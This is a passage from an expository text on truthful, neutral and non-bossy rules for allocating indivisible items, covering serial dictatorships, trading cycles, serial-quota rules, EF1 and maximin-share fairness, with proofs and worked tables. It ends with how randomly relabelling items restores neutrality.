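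Pápai proved that these *hierarchical exchange* rules are exactly those that are efficient, group strategyproof and reallocation-proof. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group can misreport so that at least one member is better off and none is worse off. Pápai also showed that, in this setting, a rule is group strategyproof exactly when it is truthful and non-bossy. *Reallocation-proofness* excludes some deals in which two agents lie together and then swap the items they receive, but only where neither agent's lie alone would have changed their own item.

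Pycia and Ünver dropped reallocation-proofness and found one more type of rule. In their *trading cycles*, an agent may be the *broker* of an item instead of its owner. The algorithm runs as before, except that the broker must point to their favourite among the other items. If everyone likes the brokered item best, the broker trades it for their second choice. They proved that trading cycles include every rule that is efficient and group strategyproof. They also gave an example in which a rule with a broker distributes items more equally than any hierarchical exchange rule.

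With three agents and three items, we can see what neutrality excludes by looking at the profiles where everyone reports the same ranking. The table compares five rules:

- **Serial dictatorship.** The agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3.
- **Sequential dictatorship.** Agent 1 chooses first. Agent 2 comes next if agent 1 takes a, and otherwise agent 3 does.
- **Top trading cycles.** Agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c.
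- **Hierarchical exchange.** Agent 1 owns a and b, and agent 2 owns c. Agent 3 inherits whatever agent 1 leaves behind.
- **Trading cycles with a broker.** Agent 1 is the broker of a, agent 2 owns b and agent 3 owns c.

Each entry lists the agents who get the best, middle and worst items, in that order.

| Everyone's ranking | Serial dictatorship | Sequential dictatorship | Top trading cycles | Hierarchical exchange | Trading cycles with a broker |
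|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| a, c, b | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| b, a, c | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| b, c, a | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| c, a, b | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| c, b, a | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

All five rules are truthful, non-bossy and efficient. Step 2 of the proof requires the entries in a column to be identical, which is true only for the serial dictatorship. Under top trading cycles, each agent gets the best item in two rows, the middle item in two and the worst in two, which is as balanced as a deterministic rule can be when all agents have the same preferences.

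Pycia and Ünver derive Svensson's theorem from their own. A neutral group strategyproof rule is efficient, so it must be a trading cycles rule, and the only neutral trading cycles rules are the serial dictatorships. This is partly because, under neutrality, an agent who owns one item must own them all. An agent who owns item a gets it whenever they rank it first, so they must also get any other item b whenever they rank b first.

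These results depend on strict preferences. Pycia and Ünver cite a result by Ehlers (2002) that when agents may be indifferent between items, no rule is both group strategyproof and efficient.

### A bossy rule that shares the advantage

Svensson's paper also shows that the theorem fails without non-bossiness, by giving a truthful, neutral and efficient rule that is not a serial dictatorship. We can build such a rule for three agents from the bossy rule that Babaioff and Manaker Morag describe. With one item each, agent 1 takes their favourite, agent 2 gets agent 1's second choice and agent 3 gets agent 1's last choice. This is inefficient because agents 2 and 3 may each prefer the other's item, so we let them swap when both gain.

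Agent 1 always gets their favourite and has no reason to lie. Agents 2 and 3 face the two-agent ownership rule, which is truthful. The rule is also neutral, because it identifies the remaining items by their place in agent 1's ranking, not by name.

Suppose agent 1 reports the ranking a, b, c and takes a. Agent 2 then owns b and agent 3 owns c. If both prefer the same remaining item, its owner keeps it; otherwise each gets the one they prefer. When all rankings are equally likely, agents 2 and 3 each get the remaining item they prefer three times out of four. Under a serial dictatorship in the order 1, 2, 3, agent 2 always gets the one they prefer and agent 3 gets theirs half the time.

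When all three agents report the same ranking, this rule gives the same result as that serial dictatorship, as step 2 of the proof requires. The argument fails at step 4, because agent 1 can change the outcome by reordering the items below their favourite. If agents 2 and 3 both want b and agent 1 reports a, c, b instead of a, b, c, then b goes to agent 3 instead of agent 2.

Agent 1's ranking determines which of the other two agents has first claim on which item, as the items' names do in the ownership rule. With only two agents, there is no third ranking to use. One weakness is that agent 1 has no reason to lie about the remaining items but also no reason to rank them carefully, so a careless report may decide who wins.

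### Is non-bossiness worth requiring?

Neutrality and truthfulness allow this rule, so the case for serial dictatorship depends partly on why a designer would want non-bossiness. Thomson's *Non-bossiness* (2014) reviews the usual reasons and finds most of them weak.

Despite its name, non-bossiness doesn't prevent one agent from having great power, since dictatorial rules satisfy it. Nor does a bossy agent benefit from its influence over others. In the models that use the property, agents care only about what they receive themselves, so agent 1 gains nothing from deciding whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets b. Satterthwaite and the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, who introduced the property in 1981, gave an example of a bossy rule in which agent 1 never receives anything but agent 1's preferences decide whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets everything.

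A better reason is to prevent collusion. In the three-agent rule, agent 3 could ask agent 1 to report a, c, b, and agent 1 would lose nothing by agreeing. Pycia and Ünver argue that such coordination is a practical concern, noting that transplant centres and doctors have at times gamed the medical system to benefit their patients. They add that lying together may be the only way for two students to exchange dormitory rooms if the college forbids trades after rooms are assigned.

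How much this matters depends on whether people do such favours. Agent 1 already gets their favourite item, so they gain nothing from the lie. Agents 2 and 3 cannot both gain by lying together, because they already swap whenever both would benefit. No group can therefore manipulate the three-agent rule to make every member better off, so the collusion needs either an agent who helps without gaining or a reward outside the model.

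Non-bossiness does not prevent all collusion if agents can reward each other afterwards. Suppose the agents choose in the order 1, 2, 3, and their true rankings are a, b, c for agent 1; b, c, a for agent 2; and b, a, c for agent 3. Honest reports give them a, b and c respectively. If agent 1 takes b instead, agent 2 takes c and agent 3 gets a. Agents 1 and 3 then swap, so agent 1 still ends up with a and agent 3 gets b, their favourite. The serial dictatorship is non-bossy, but this deal still leaves agent 2 with c instead of b. Pápai observed that excluding all deals of this kind would conflict with group strategyproofness and efficiency.

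Thomson argues that non-bossiness is often either too weak or too strong. It captures only part of the stronger properties that would justify it, yet it can exclude rules with clear advantages, as it does here. Thomson defends it mainly on technical grounds, because it helps researchers describe whole classes of rules. Svensson uses it in his proof to extend the argument from six profiles to all 216.

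Serial dictatorship also follows from conditions that include neither non-bossiness nor neutrality. *Breaking Ties among Equals* proves that serial dictatorships are the only truthful rules that meet two conditions. The first is that no item goes unused if someone would prefer it to their own. The second, fair treatment of equals, is that a fixed priority order settles every conflict between agents with identical reports.

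Suppose agent 1 has the highest priority and likes x best, but agent 2 gets x. Let agent 2 copy agent 1's ranking. Agent 2 must still get x, because otherwise they would gain by going back to their old report. The two agents then report the same ranking, but agent 2 does better, which contradicts agent 1's higher priority. So agent 1 always gets their favourite, and the same argument applies to the next agent and the remaining items.

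This condition excludes the three-agent bossy rule, because agent 2 wins some conflicts with agent 3 and loses others. It also excludes rules under which one agent owns a and another owns b. *Breaking Ties among Equals* suggests that a fixed priority is fair when it reflects something like seniority, waiting time or a lottery held in advance. Without such a basis, a designer has less reason to let the same agent win every conflict.

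## Several items for each agent: neutrality, truthfulness and fair shares

When agents can receive several items each, a serial dictatorship must also specify how many items each agent takes on their turn. The rule is truthful and neutral as long as these numbers are fixed in advance. But when there are many more goods than agents, every choice of numbers leaves some agent far short of a fair share at some profile. Neutrality causes only part of this loss, and for two agents we can work out which part.

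Suppose a deterministic rule divides m goods among n agents without payments. Each agent has additive values of zero or more, so a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods.

### Two standards of fairness

One agent *envies* another if they value the other's bundle more than their own. Envy is sometimes unavoidable, as when two heirs both want the only car. An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end that envy.

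Suppose two heirs both value the goods a, b, c and d at 8, 4, 2 and 1. If heir 1 gets a and b, heir 2 has goods worth 3 and envies heir 1's bundle, which is worth 12. Without a, that bundle is still worth 4, so the allocation is not EF1. If heir 1 gets a and d instead, heir 2 has b and c, worth 6, and envies heir 1's bundle, which is worth 9. Without a, that bundle is worth only 1, so this allocation is EF1.

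The maximin share, or MMS, compares a bundle not with other people's bundles but with a benchmark, the worst bundle in the agent's own best division of the goods. For an agent i who values a bundle S at vᵢ(S),

MMSᵢ = the maximum, over all divisions (S₁, …, Sₙ), of the smallest of vᵢ(S₁), …, vᵢ(Sₙ).

Either heir in the example could put good a in one bundle and the other three goods in a second. The worse bundle is worth 7, which is the maximin share. With three heirs, the best division puts a in one bundle, b in another, and c and d in the third, so the maximin share falls to 3.

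With two agents, cut and choose always gives each agent at least their maximin share. One agent divides the goods into two bundles, as equal as possible by their own values, and the other picks a bundle. This procedure is neutral but not truthful. Suppose the cutter values goods a, b, c and d at 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the chooser wants only d. An honest cutter separates a from the rest and gets a, worth 8. A cutter who instead separates d from the rest gets a, b and c, worth 14.

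With three or more agents, there may be no allocation that gives every agent their full maximin share. *Fair Enough* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2018) gives profiles where this happens and proves that some allocation always gives every agent at least two thirds of their share. Researchers therefore ask what fraction of this share a rule can guarantee to every agent at every profile.

### Round robin: neutral and fair, but open to lies

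Round robin, in which agents take turns picking one good until none are left, always produces an EF1 allocation if everyone is honest. Suppose agent 1 picks before agent 2 in every round. Agent 1 likes each of their picks at least as much as agent 2's pick in the same round, so agent 1 does not envy agent 2. Agent 2 may envy agent 1, but not once we set aside agent 1's first pick, because agent 2 likes each of their own picks at least as much as agent 1's pick in the next round. Round robin is also neutral as long as no agent values two goods equally.

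It is not truthful, as the heirs dividing a car, a piano and a bicycle showed. Numbers show how much a lie can gain:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

If both are honest, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, agent 1 takes c and agent 2 gets d. Each has goods worth 7. But agent 2 has no interest in a, so agent 1 can safely leave it for later. If agent 1 takes b first, agent 2 takes c, agent 1 takes a and agent 2 gets d. Agent 1 now has goods worth 11 and agent 2 has goods worth 6.

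The lie depends on knowing what agent 2 wants. If agent 2 had the same values as agent 1, agent 2 would take a, leaving agent 1 with b and c, worth 6 instead of 7. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures this risk by how many other agents' reports an agent must know to find a lie that may help and cannot hurt them. For round robin the number is at most one, however many agents there are. The paper also designs an EF1 rule for which the number is n − 1, meaning every other agent's report.

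### Every truthful rule for two agents

For two agents with additive values, *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* describes all the truthful rules that hand out every good. These *picking-exchange* rules sort the goods by name into up to four groups. In one group, agent 1 takes the bundle it likes best from a fixed list, and agent 2 gets the rest of the group. A second group works the same way with the roles reversed. Each agent starts out owning one of the other two groups, and the rule carries out swaps between them from a fixed list whenever both agents gain.

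In one of the paper's examples of the exchange part, agent 1 owns a, b and c, agent 2 owns d and e, and the only possible swap is b and c for d. Agent 1 values goods a to e at 6, 2, 3, 7 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1, 6, 1, 4 and 7. Both agents prefer the goods they would receive to those they would give up, so the rule makes the swap, which raises agent 1's total from 11 to 13 and agent 2's from 11 to 14.

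Nobody can gain by lying under such a rule. An agent who picks from a fixed list does best by picking their true favourite, and lying about a swap can only block one they want or allow one they don't. The possible swaps must not overlap, because if two of them involved the same good, an agent who preferred one could block the other by pretending to dislike it.

It is harder to show that no other truthful rules exist. The proof starts from an agent's power to secure a good. An agent *strongly desires* a set of goods if they value each good in it more than all the goods outside it together. An agent *controls* a set if they get all of it whenever they strongly desire it. Suppose that at some profile both agents strongly desire a set S, and agent 1 gets all of S. Then agent 1 controls S:

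1. Let agent 2 change their report in any way. Agent 2 still gets nothing from S. Otherwise agent 2 would have gained by making this change at the original profile, where a single good from S was worth more to them than everything outside it.
2. Now let agent 1 switch to any other report that strongly desires S. Agent 1 still gets all of S, because otherwise they could gain by going back to their first report.

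If both agents strongly want the same single good, one of them must get it. So under every truthful rule of this kind, each good has exactly one agent who controls it.

### Why neutrality leaves only "one agent picks k goods"

Suppose agent 1 controls a. If the rule is neutral, swapping the names a and b shows that agent 1 controls b too, and the same holds for every other good. Agent 2 therefore controls nothing and has no menu to choose from. The rule offers agent 1 a fixed menu of bundles and gives agent 2 the remainder.

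Call this menu M. If we apply a renaming π to both reports, neutrality requires the new menu to be πM. But agent 1's menu does not depend on agent 2's report, so it must still be M, and hence πM = M for every renaming π. So if M contains one bundle of k goods, it contains all of them. Agent 1 always prefers more goods to fewer, so only the largest k on the menu matters, and agent 1 takes their k favourite goods.

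With four goods, this leaves eight rules, one for each choice of which agent picks and whether that agent takes one, two, three or all four goods. The argument assumes that no agent is indifferent between two bundles, because breaking ties might require the rule to refer to the goods by name.

### Four goods and two agents

None of these eight rules is EF1. For each number of goods the picker takes, the table gives values at which the rule fails. Both agents have the same values. The last column compares the envious agent's bundle with the other bundle without its best good.

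| Goods the picker takes | Both agents' values | Picker's bundle | Other agent's bundle | Who still envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 6, 5, 3 | 7 | 14 | The picker (7 against 8) |
| 2 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 12 | 3 | The other agent (3 against 4) |
| 3 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 14 | 1 | The other agent (1 against 6) |
| 4 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 | 0 | The other agent (0 against 7) |

A rule that uses the goods' names can do better. It puts a and b in one pair and c and d in another. Agent 1 picks a good from the first pair, agent 2 picks one from the second, and each also gets the good the other leaves. This is a picking-exchange rule, so it is truthful. It also hands out all four goods and is EF1. If agent 1 takes a, agent 2 has b and one good from the second pair. Without that last good, agent 2 has only b, which agent 1 likes no more than a. The same argument works for agent 2.

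At the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, agent 1 takes a and agent 2 takes c. Agent 1 ends up with a and d, worth 9, and agent 2 with b and c, worth 6. Now swap the names a and d in both reports. A neutral rule would give agent 1 the goods a and d again. Under this rule, agent 1 now picks b, agent 2 picks d, and agent 1 has the bundle worth 6. The names decide which agent does better, as they did when Ana and Ben each had first claim on one room. (Drawing the pairs at random would remove this dependence, but the rule would no longer be deterministic.)

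The pairs need not be arbitrary. If a and b are paintings and c and d are rings, the rule distinguishes only between kinds of goods. Swapping the names of the two paintings swaps them in the outcome, so the rule has the weaker, category-wise neutrality of *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains*. This may seem to contradict that paper's main theorem, which covers agents who each receive one item from each of two or more categories. Under that theorem, the only truthful, non-bossy and category-wise neutral rules are serial dictatorships, in which each agent in turn takes a whole bundle.

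The two results assume different preferences. In the paper's seminar example, a student may want an early date with an easy topic and a late date with a hard one, so their favourite topic depends on the date they get. An heir with preferences of that kind could not choose between paintings without knowing which ring they will get. With additive values, an heir ranks the paintings the same way whichever ring they get.

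Consider truthful rules that divide all the goods between two agents. Four is the only number of goods for which some such rule is EF1 but no neutral one is. With three goods, the rule that lets one agent pick a good and gives the other agent the remaining two is both neutral and EF1. With five or more, no such rule is EF1, neutral or not.

To see why, suppose agent 1 controls two goods and both agents care almost only about these. Agent 1 then gets both, so the allocation is not EF1. Neither agent may therefore control a pair. According to *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, with three or more goods each agent must then either pick a single good from a group or own at most one good. With five goods, one of the groups has at least three. Suppose agent 1 picks one of a, b and c, and agent 2 picks one of d and e. If agent 1 values a, b, c and d equally and e at almost nothing,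 and agent 2 prefers d to e, then agent 1 gets one good it values and agent 2 gets three, which violates EF1. Any other split of the goods fails similarly.

### More than two agents: serial-quota rules

The *serial-quota* rule is the natural extension of "one agent picks k goods". The agents choose in a fixed order, and each takes a number of goods fixed in advance. Babaioff and Manaker Morag prove that for any number of agents with strict preferences over bundles, a rule is truthful, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial-quota rule. The result holds for any domain of preferences that is closed under renaming the goods and contains all lexicographic preferences, in which each good outweighs all lower-ranked goods combined. It also covers rules that leave some goods unallocated.

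Each agent must take all their goods in one turn, because an agent who has to wait between turns can gain by leaving their favorite good for later. Suppose agents 1 and 2 divide three goods, picking one at a time in the order 1, 2, 1. Agent 1 ranks the goods a, b, c and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a. If both pick honestly, agent 1 gets a and c. If agent 1 takes b first, agent 2 takes c, and agent 1 gets a and b. Agent 1 gains from this lie even with lexicographic preferences.

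Like the proof of Svensson's theorem for single items, the proof uses monotonicity, now applied to bundles: the outcome stays the same if no agent moves a bundle from below the one they receive to above it. The steps are:

1. **With lexicographic preferences, the rule leaves no mutually beneficial swap.** Suppose agent 1 holds x, agent 2 holds y, and both would gain by exchanging them. Let each of them report their other goods first, then the good they want, then the good they hold, and let everyone else put their own goods first. The argument that made Svensson's rules efficient now applies. By monotonicity the outcome does not change, but swapping the names x and y and using monotonicity again shows that the rule must exchange the two goods at the same profile, which is a contradiction. The same argument covers longer cycles, and together they make the rule Pareto efficient on this domain.
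2. **With lexicographic preferences, the rule is a serial-quota rule.** This follows from efficiency and the other properties by an argument adapted from Hatfield's 2009 work on quotas.
3. **The quotas hold for all preferences.** Take any profile, and let each agent switch to a lexicographic report that puts the goods they received first. The outcome stays the same, and by step 2 each agent receives their quota at the new profile. So they received it at the old one too.
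4. **The first agent always gets their favourite bundle.** Let the first agent's quota be q, and suppose they received some bundle other than their favourite q goods. They could instead send a lexicographic report with those q goods at the top. Whatever they then received, the other agents could switch to lexicographic reports that put their own goods first without changing anything, and at that profile the first agent picks first and gets the q goods. So the lie would succeed, which a truthful rule does not allow.
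5. **The argument repeats.** Once the first agent has taken their goods, the rule that divides the rest among the others is again truthful, non-bossy and neutral.

The proof allows for unallocated goods by adding an imaginary agent who receives them and whose report has no effect. That agent must come last in the order, so the real agents still face a serial-quota rule.

Efficiency holds only in the lexicographic part of the proof. With additive values, a serial-quota rule may produce an allocation in which two agents would both gain by trading bundles. The theorem also implies that even if agents report an exact value for every good, a rule with these properties can use only the ranking of bundles that those values produce, not how strongly an agent wants something.

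### What fixed quotas cost

A serial-quota rule guarantees very little of the maximin share. If the agents before the last one take n or more goods between them, they may take the only n goods the last agent values. If the last agent values those goods equally, their maximin share is the value of one of them, but they get nothing they value. An agent whose quota is zero also gets nothing. So a serial-quota rule that guarantees every agent a positive fraction of the maximin share must give every agent but the last a quota of one, and it does best to give the last agent all the remaining goods.

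Under this rule the last agent always gets their full maximin share. The others have taken only n − 1 goods, so at least one of the n bundles in the last agent's own best division is untouched. The agent just before them does worst. By then n − 2 goods have gone, which leaves at least two bundles untouched in this agent's best division. Those two bundles contain at most m − n + 2 goods, so one of them has at most half that number, rounded down. The agent can take the best good in that bundle, and so gets at least

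1 / ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋

of their maximin share. (The half-brackets mean rounding down.) This agent may get no more than that. They may value n − 2 goods very highly, all of which the earlier agents take, and the rest at 1 each. The maximin share is then ⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋, and the agent gets 1. For any number of goods from n + 2 upwards, Babaioff and Manaker Morag conclude that no truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule has a better guarantee. If five agents divide 1,000 goods, it is 1/498.

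To satisfy EF1, the designer has to throw goods away. If an agent other than the last takes two goods, a later agent may have wanted both far more than anything still available. If the last agent gets three, an earlier agent who values all goods about equally has only one, while the last agent still has two after one is removed. The last agent can have two goods, because each earlier agent prefers their own pick to either of them. The rule can therefore hand out at most n + 1 goods, so with five agents and 1,000 goods it discards at least 994. Round robin hands out all of them and is EF1 if agents report their preferences honestly.

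A serial-quota rule is Pareto efficient only if it hands out every good and nobody except the first agent takes more than one. Fairness allows only the last agent to take more than one, so a serial-quota rule can be both efficient and fair only if there are no more goods than agents.

The same family of rules works much better for chores, which agents want to avoid. According to *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (2026), Aziz, Li and Wu found a deterministic truthful rule under which each agent's burden is at most on the order of log(m/n) times their maximin share. One reason is that the burden of a single chore never exceeds an agent's maximin share, since some bundle in any division has to contain that chore. An agent who picks late is safe if they take few chores, and agents who pick early can take many because they choose the ones they find least burdensome. With goods,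 one item may hold nearly all the value, and an agent who doesn't get it cannot make up the loss with other items.

### What is possible when honesty is not an issue

Without truthfulness, the guarantees are far higher. Huang and Zhou (2025), in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, guarantee 7/9 of the maximin share for any number of agents and goods, which is still the best fraction that covers every case. Babaioff and Frosh (2026), in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, list higher fractions for small groups. The table sets these beside the best truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule for 100 goods:

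| Agents | Best known guarantee without truthfulness | Best truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule, 100 goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/50 |
| 3 | 11/12 | 1/49 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/49 |
| 10 | 7/9 | 1/46 |

If truthfulness is not required, the guarantee for very large groups comes close to the full share. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* that for any fixed shortfall, however small, an allocation within that shortfall exists once the number of agents, n, is large enough. Feige and Grinberg independently proved the same for goods. The shortfall shrinks slowly, and for large n it is sometimes at least of the order of 1/(log n)².

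Neutrality does not contribute to the gap between the two columns when people report honestly and have no ties in their preferences. The maximin share does not depend on the goods' names, so a designer can choose a fair allocation for one profile in each group of profiles that differ only in those names, then rename the goods in it to get fair allocations for the rest. The difficulty arises when the designer also wants the mechanism to be truthful.

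### Where neutrality is not to blame

For two agents and m goods, dropping neutrality doesn't improve the maximin share guarantee of truthful rules that hand out every good. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* proves that no such rule can guarantee each agent more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of their maximin share. The neutral rule in which one agent picks a single good and the other gets the rest already guarantees that much.

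A rule that lets an agent control two goods guarantees the other agent no positive fraction of their maximin share, since that agent may care only about those two. Except for those in which an agent owns a single good, the remaining rules let agent 1 pick one good from a group of s and agent 2 pick one from the other m − s. Suppose both groups have at least two goods. Agent 1 may value each good in their own group at 1, one good in the other group at s, and everything else at almost nothing. Their maximin share is then about s, because they could put the good worth s on one side and their whole group on the other. If agent 2 takes the good worth s, agent 1 gets about 1, which is 1/s of their maximin share. By the same reasoning, agent 2 may get as little as 1/(m − s) of theirs. The larger group has at least half the goods, so such a rule cannot guarantee more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of the maximin share.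 The rule with two fixed pairs does better than every neutral rule on EF1, but it only matches the best neutral rule on maximin shares, where both guarantee half.

Less is known about three or more agents. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* describes a large family of truthful rules in which each agent has their own goods to pick from, several agents can join in one exchange, and another truthful rule divides what one agent leaves behind among the others. These rules need not be neutral, and the family does not include every truthful rule. Babaioff and Manaker Morag name two open problems: the limits on fairness for more than two agents when rules need not be neutral, and the limits for neutral rules when they may be bossy. The second problem matters to anyone who shares Thomson's doubts about non-bossiness.

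Babaioff and Frosh prove, without assuming neutrality or non-bossiness, that no truthful rule guarantees more than 6/7 of the maximin share to three agents, or more than 9/10 to four or more. These limits hold even if the rule may discard goods or use chance, with agents judging lotteries by their expected value. The 9/10 limit applies with only n + 5 goods, a case in which some allocation always gives every agent their full share, so the shortfall comes entirely from requiring truthfulness. But both limits are far above 1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋, so for three or more agents, a deterministic truthful rule that uses the goods' names might still do much better than every neutral and non-bossy one.

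Efficiency is also hard to combine with truthfulness whether or not the rule is neutral. Garg and Psomas (2022), in *Efficient Mechanisms without Money*, show that if two agents have additive values and may value some goods at zero, every truthful and Pareto efficient rule, even a randomized one, is a dictatorship in which one agent gets everything they want. If all values must be positive, a few more deterministic rules qualify. In one, agent 1 owns one good and agent 2 owns the others, and they swap everything if both prefer to. This rule is not neutral, because it treats one good differently from the rest, and it is hardly fairer than a dictatorship.

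### Preferences that make fairness possible

These limits depend on agents being free to hold almost any additive values, and in particular on a conflict between two kinds of agent. An agent who cares about only a few goods loses if others take several before them, while an agent who values all goods about equally loses if they may take only one. A designer who can rule out either kind is less constrained.

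Lexicographic preferences exclude the second kind. The rule in which each agent except the last picks one good in turn, and the last agent gets all the rest, is then fair, even though the last agent may receive hundreds of goods. Every earlier agent prefers their single good to the last agent's entire bundle, because they chose it while all those goods were available. Later agents may envy earlier ones, but each earlier agent has only one good, and removing it ends the envy. The allocation is therefore *EFX*, which is stronger than EF1 because envy must disappear whichever good we remove. It also gives every agent their maximin share.

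Hosseini and colleagues prove that rules of this form are the only ones that are EFX, Pareto efficient, truthful, non-bossy and neutral when preferences are lexicographic. That assumption may be realistic for an estate with one house, one car and some kitchen appliances. But with 1,000 books of similar value, the same rule would give four of five heirs one book each and the fifth the other 996.

*Binary* values, under which an agent either wants a good or doesn't, also help. Halpern and colleagues (2020) and Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), both cited by Garg and Psomas, show that truthfulness, Pareto efficiency and approximate fairness are compatible when such values are additive. A rule can give goods only to agents who want them, make the number each agent receives as equal as possible, and favour agents in a fixed order when exact equality is impossible.

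Suppose heir 1 wants a, b, c and d, and heir 2 wants only a and b. Heir 1 gets c and d, and heir 2 gets a and b. If heir 2 pretends to want all four, each heir still gets two goods, but heir 2 may get c or d, which they have no use for. If heir 1 pretends to want only a and b, the heirs split those two, and heir 1 gets one useful good instead of two.

The rule is EF1. If another agent's bundle contained at least two more goods that an agent wanted than the agent's own bundle did, moving one of those goods to the agent would make the numbers more equal. Each agent also gets their maximin share, which is ⌊k/n⌋ for an agent who wants k goods. By EF1, each of the other n − 1 bundles contains at most one more wanted good than the agent's own, so the agent has at least ⌊k/n⌋ of them.

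Binary values always involve ties, so full neutrality is impossible, as it was for the two heirs who valued a car and a piano equally. But renaming the goods does not change how many useful goods the agents could receive, so under this rule it never changes how much anyone values their bundle.

This weaker form of neutrality can fail when agents care about whole bundles. *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations* (2026) considers agents for whom each bundle is either satisfactory or not. Its rule satisfies as many agents as possible, keeps the satisfied agents' bundles as small as possible in total, and breaks remaining ties by a fixed order over allocations. The rule is Pareto efficient and meets a version of EFX, and no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. But the order refers to the goods by name. Suppose the first allocation in the order gives heir 1 the car and heir 2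 the piano. If both heirs want only the car, heir 1 gets it, but if both want only the piano, heir 2 gets it.

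## Lotteries over labels: neutrality restored by chance

Many truthful rules fail neutrality only because they refer to an item or candidate by name. For example, a rule may specify that Ana owns room 1, that only candidates a and b can win, or that goods a and b form a pair. A designer can keep such a rule and randomly shuffle the names before each use. The outcome then depends on chance, but no name has an advantage, and still nobody has a reason to lie.

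### Shuffling the names

*Averaging over labels* turns any deterministic rule f for m items into a lottery:

1. Draw a renaming π at random, with all m! renamings equally likely.
2. Rename the items in every report and run f on the renamed profile πP.
3. Undo the renaming in the outcome.

If π⁻¹ is the renaming that undoes π, the outcome after drawing π is π⁻¹f(πP).

This lottery is truthful whichever renaming is drawn. Suppose that after some draw π, an agent with true preference R would gain by reporting R′. Let P be the honest profile and P′ the profile with the lie. The agent then prefers π⁻¹f(πP′) to π⁻¹f(πP). If we apply π to all the items, an agent with true preference πR prefers f(πP′) to f(πP), and so would gain under f by reporting πR′. This is impossible because f is truthful. The organiser can therefore announce the draw before anyone reports, and still no agent can gain by lying.

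The argument needs a domain that contains πR whenever it contains R, so it does not cover single-peaked preferences.

A random rule is neutral if renaming the items in every report renames the outcomes of the lottery in the same way and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Averaging achieves this. At a renamed profile τP, drawing π gives the outcome π⁻¹f(πτP). Let ρ = πτ be the renaming that first applies τ and then π. Since π⁻¹ = τρ⁻¹, the outcome equals τ[ρ⁻¹f(ρP)], which is τ applied to the outcome the procedure returns at P when it draws ρ. As π runs through all m! renamings, ρ takes each of them exactly once. The lottery at τP is therefore the lottery at P with its outcomes renamed by τ.

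Averaging over labels makes any rule f neutral, even one that breaks ties alphabetically, because the neutrality proof does not assume that f is truthful or that preferences are strict. Averaging also works on symmetric inputs, where a deterministic neutral rule cannot choose. If two heirs each value a car and a piano equally, a coin can decide who gets which, and swapping the names of the two items leaves the fifty-fifty lottery unchanged.

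### What each draw keeps

If f satisfies a condition at every profile, and the condition does not refer to specific items, then the outcome satisfies it for every draw of π. For example, π⁻¹f(πP) is EF1 at P exactly when f(πP) is EF1 at πP.

| Property of the original rule | After averaging over labels |
|---|---|
| Feasibility (nobody gets an item that someone else has) | Holds after every draw |
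| Pareto efficiency of the outcome | Holds after every draw |
| EF1, or a guaranteed fraction of the maximin share | Holds after every draw |
| Equal treatment of the agents | Holds |
| One definite outcome for each profile | Lost, unless the rule was already neutral |
| No other lottery is better for everyone | May fail |

If a designer accepts lotteries, neutrality does not conflict with truthfulness combined with conditions that hold in every draw. If any rule is truthful and meets those conditions, its average over all relabelings of the alternatives does too, and is neutral.

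Averaging a rule over all relabelings makes it neutral but does not otherwise improve it. The rule that always elects a becomes a lottery that ignores the ballots and gives every candidate the same chance. A dictatorship is already neutral, so averaging leaves it unchanged. With two agents and five or more goods, no truthful rule that hands out every good is EF1, so there is no such rule to average.

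### Two rooms and four goods

Under the ownership rule, Ana owns room 1, Ben owns room 2, and they swap if both gain. There are only two ways to rename the rooms, and one of them makes Ben the owner of room 1. If Ana and Ben want different rooms, both get their favourite whichever renaming is drawn. If they want the same room, each gets it with probability 1/2. Tossing a coin for first pick produces the same lottery at all four preference profiles.

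The shuffle removes the advantage of owning the more popular room. If each agent prefers room 1 with probability 80%, each gets their favourite 66% of the time. Without the shuffle, the owner of room 1 gets their favourite 96% of the time and the other agent 36%.

For the four-goods rule, in which each agent picks one good from their own pair and also gets what the other leaves, averaging means drawing the pairs at random. Suppose both agents value the goods a, b, c and d at 8, 4, 2 and 1. There are three ways to form the pairs:

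| Pairs | Agent who picks from the pair containing a | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | a and d, worth 9 | b and c, worth 6 |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | a and d, worth 9 | b and c, worth 6 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | a and c, worth 10 | b and d, worth 5 |

Each agent is equally likely to pick from either pair, so each has an expected value of 7.5. Every division is EF1, since the agent with the less valuable bundle stops envying the other once good a is removed from the other's bundle. No deterministic rule that allocates all four goods is truthful, neutral and EF1, but this lottery has all three properties after every draw.

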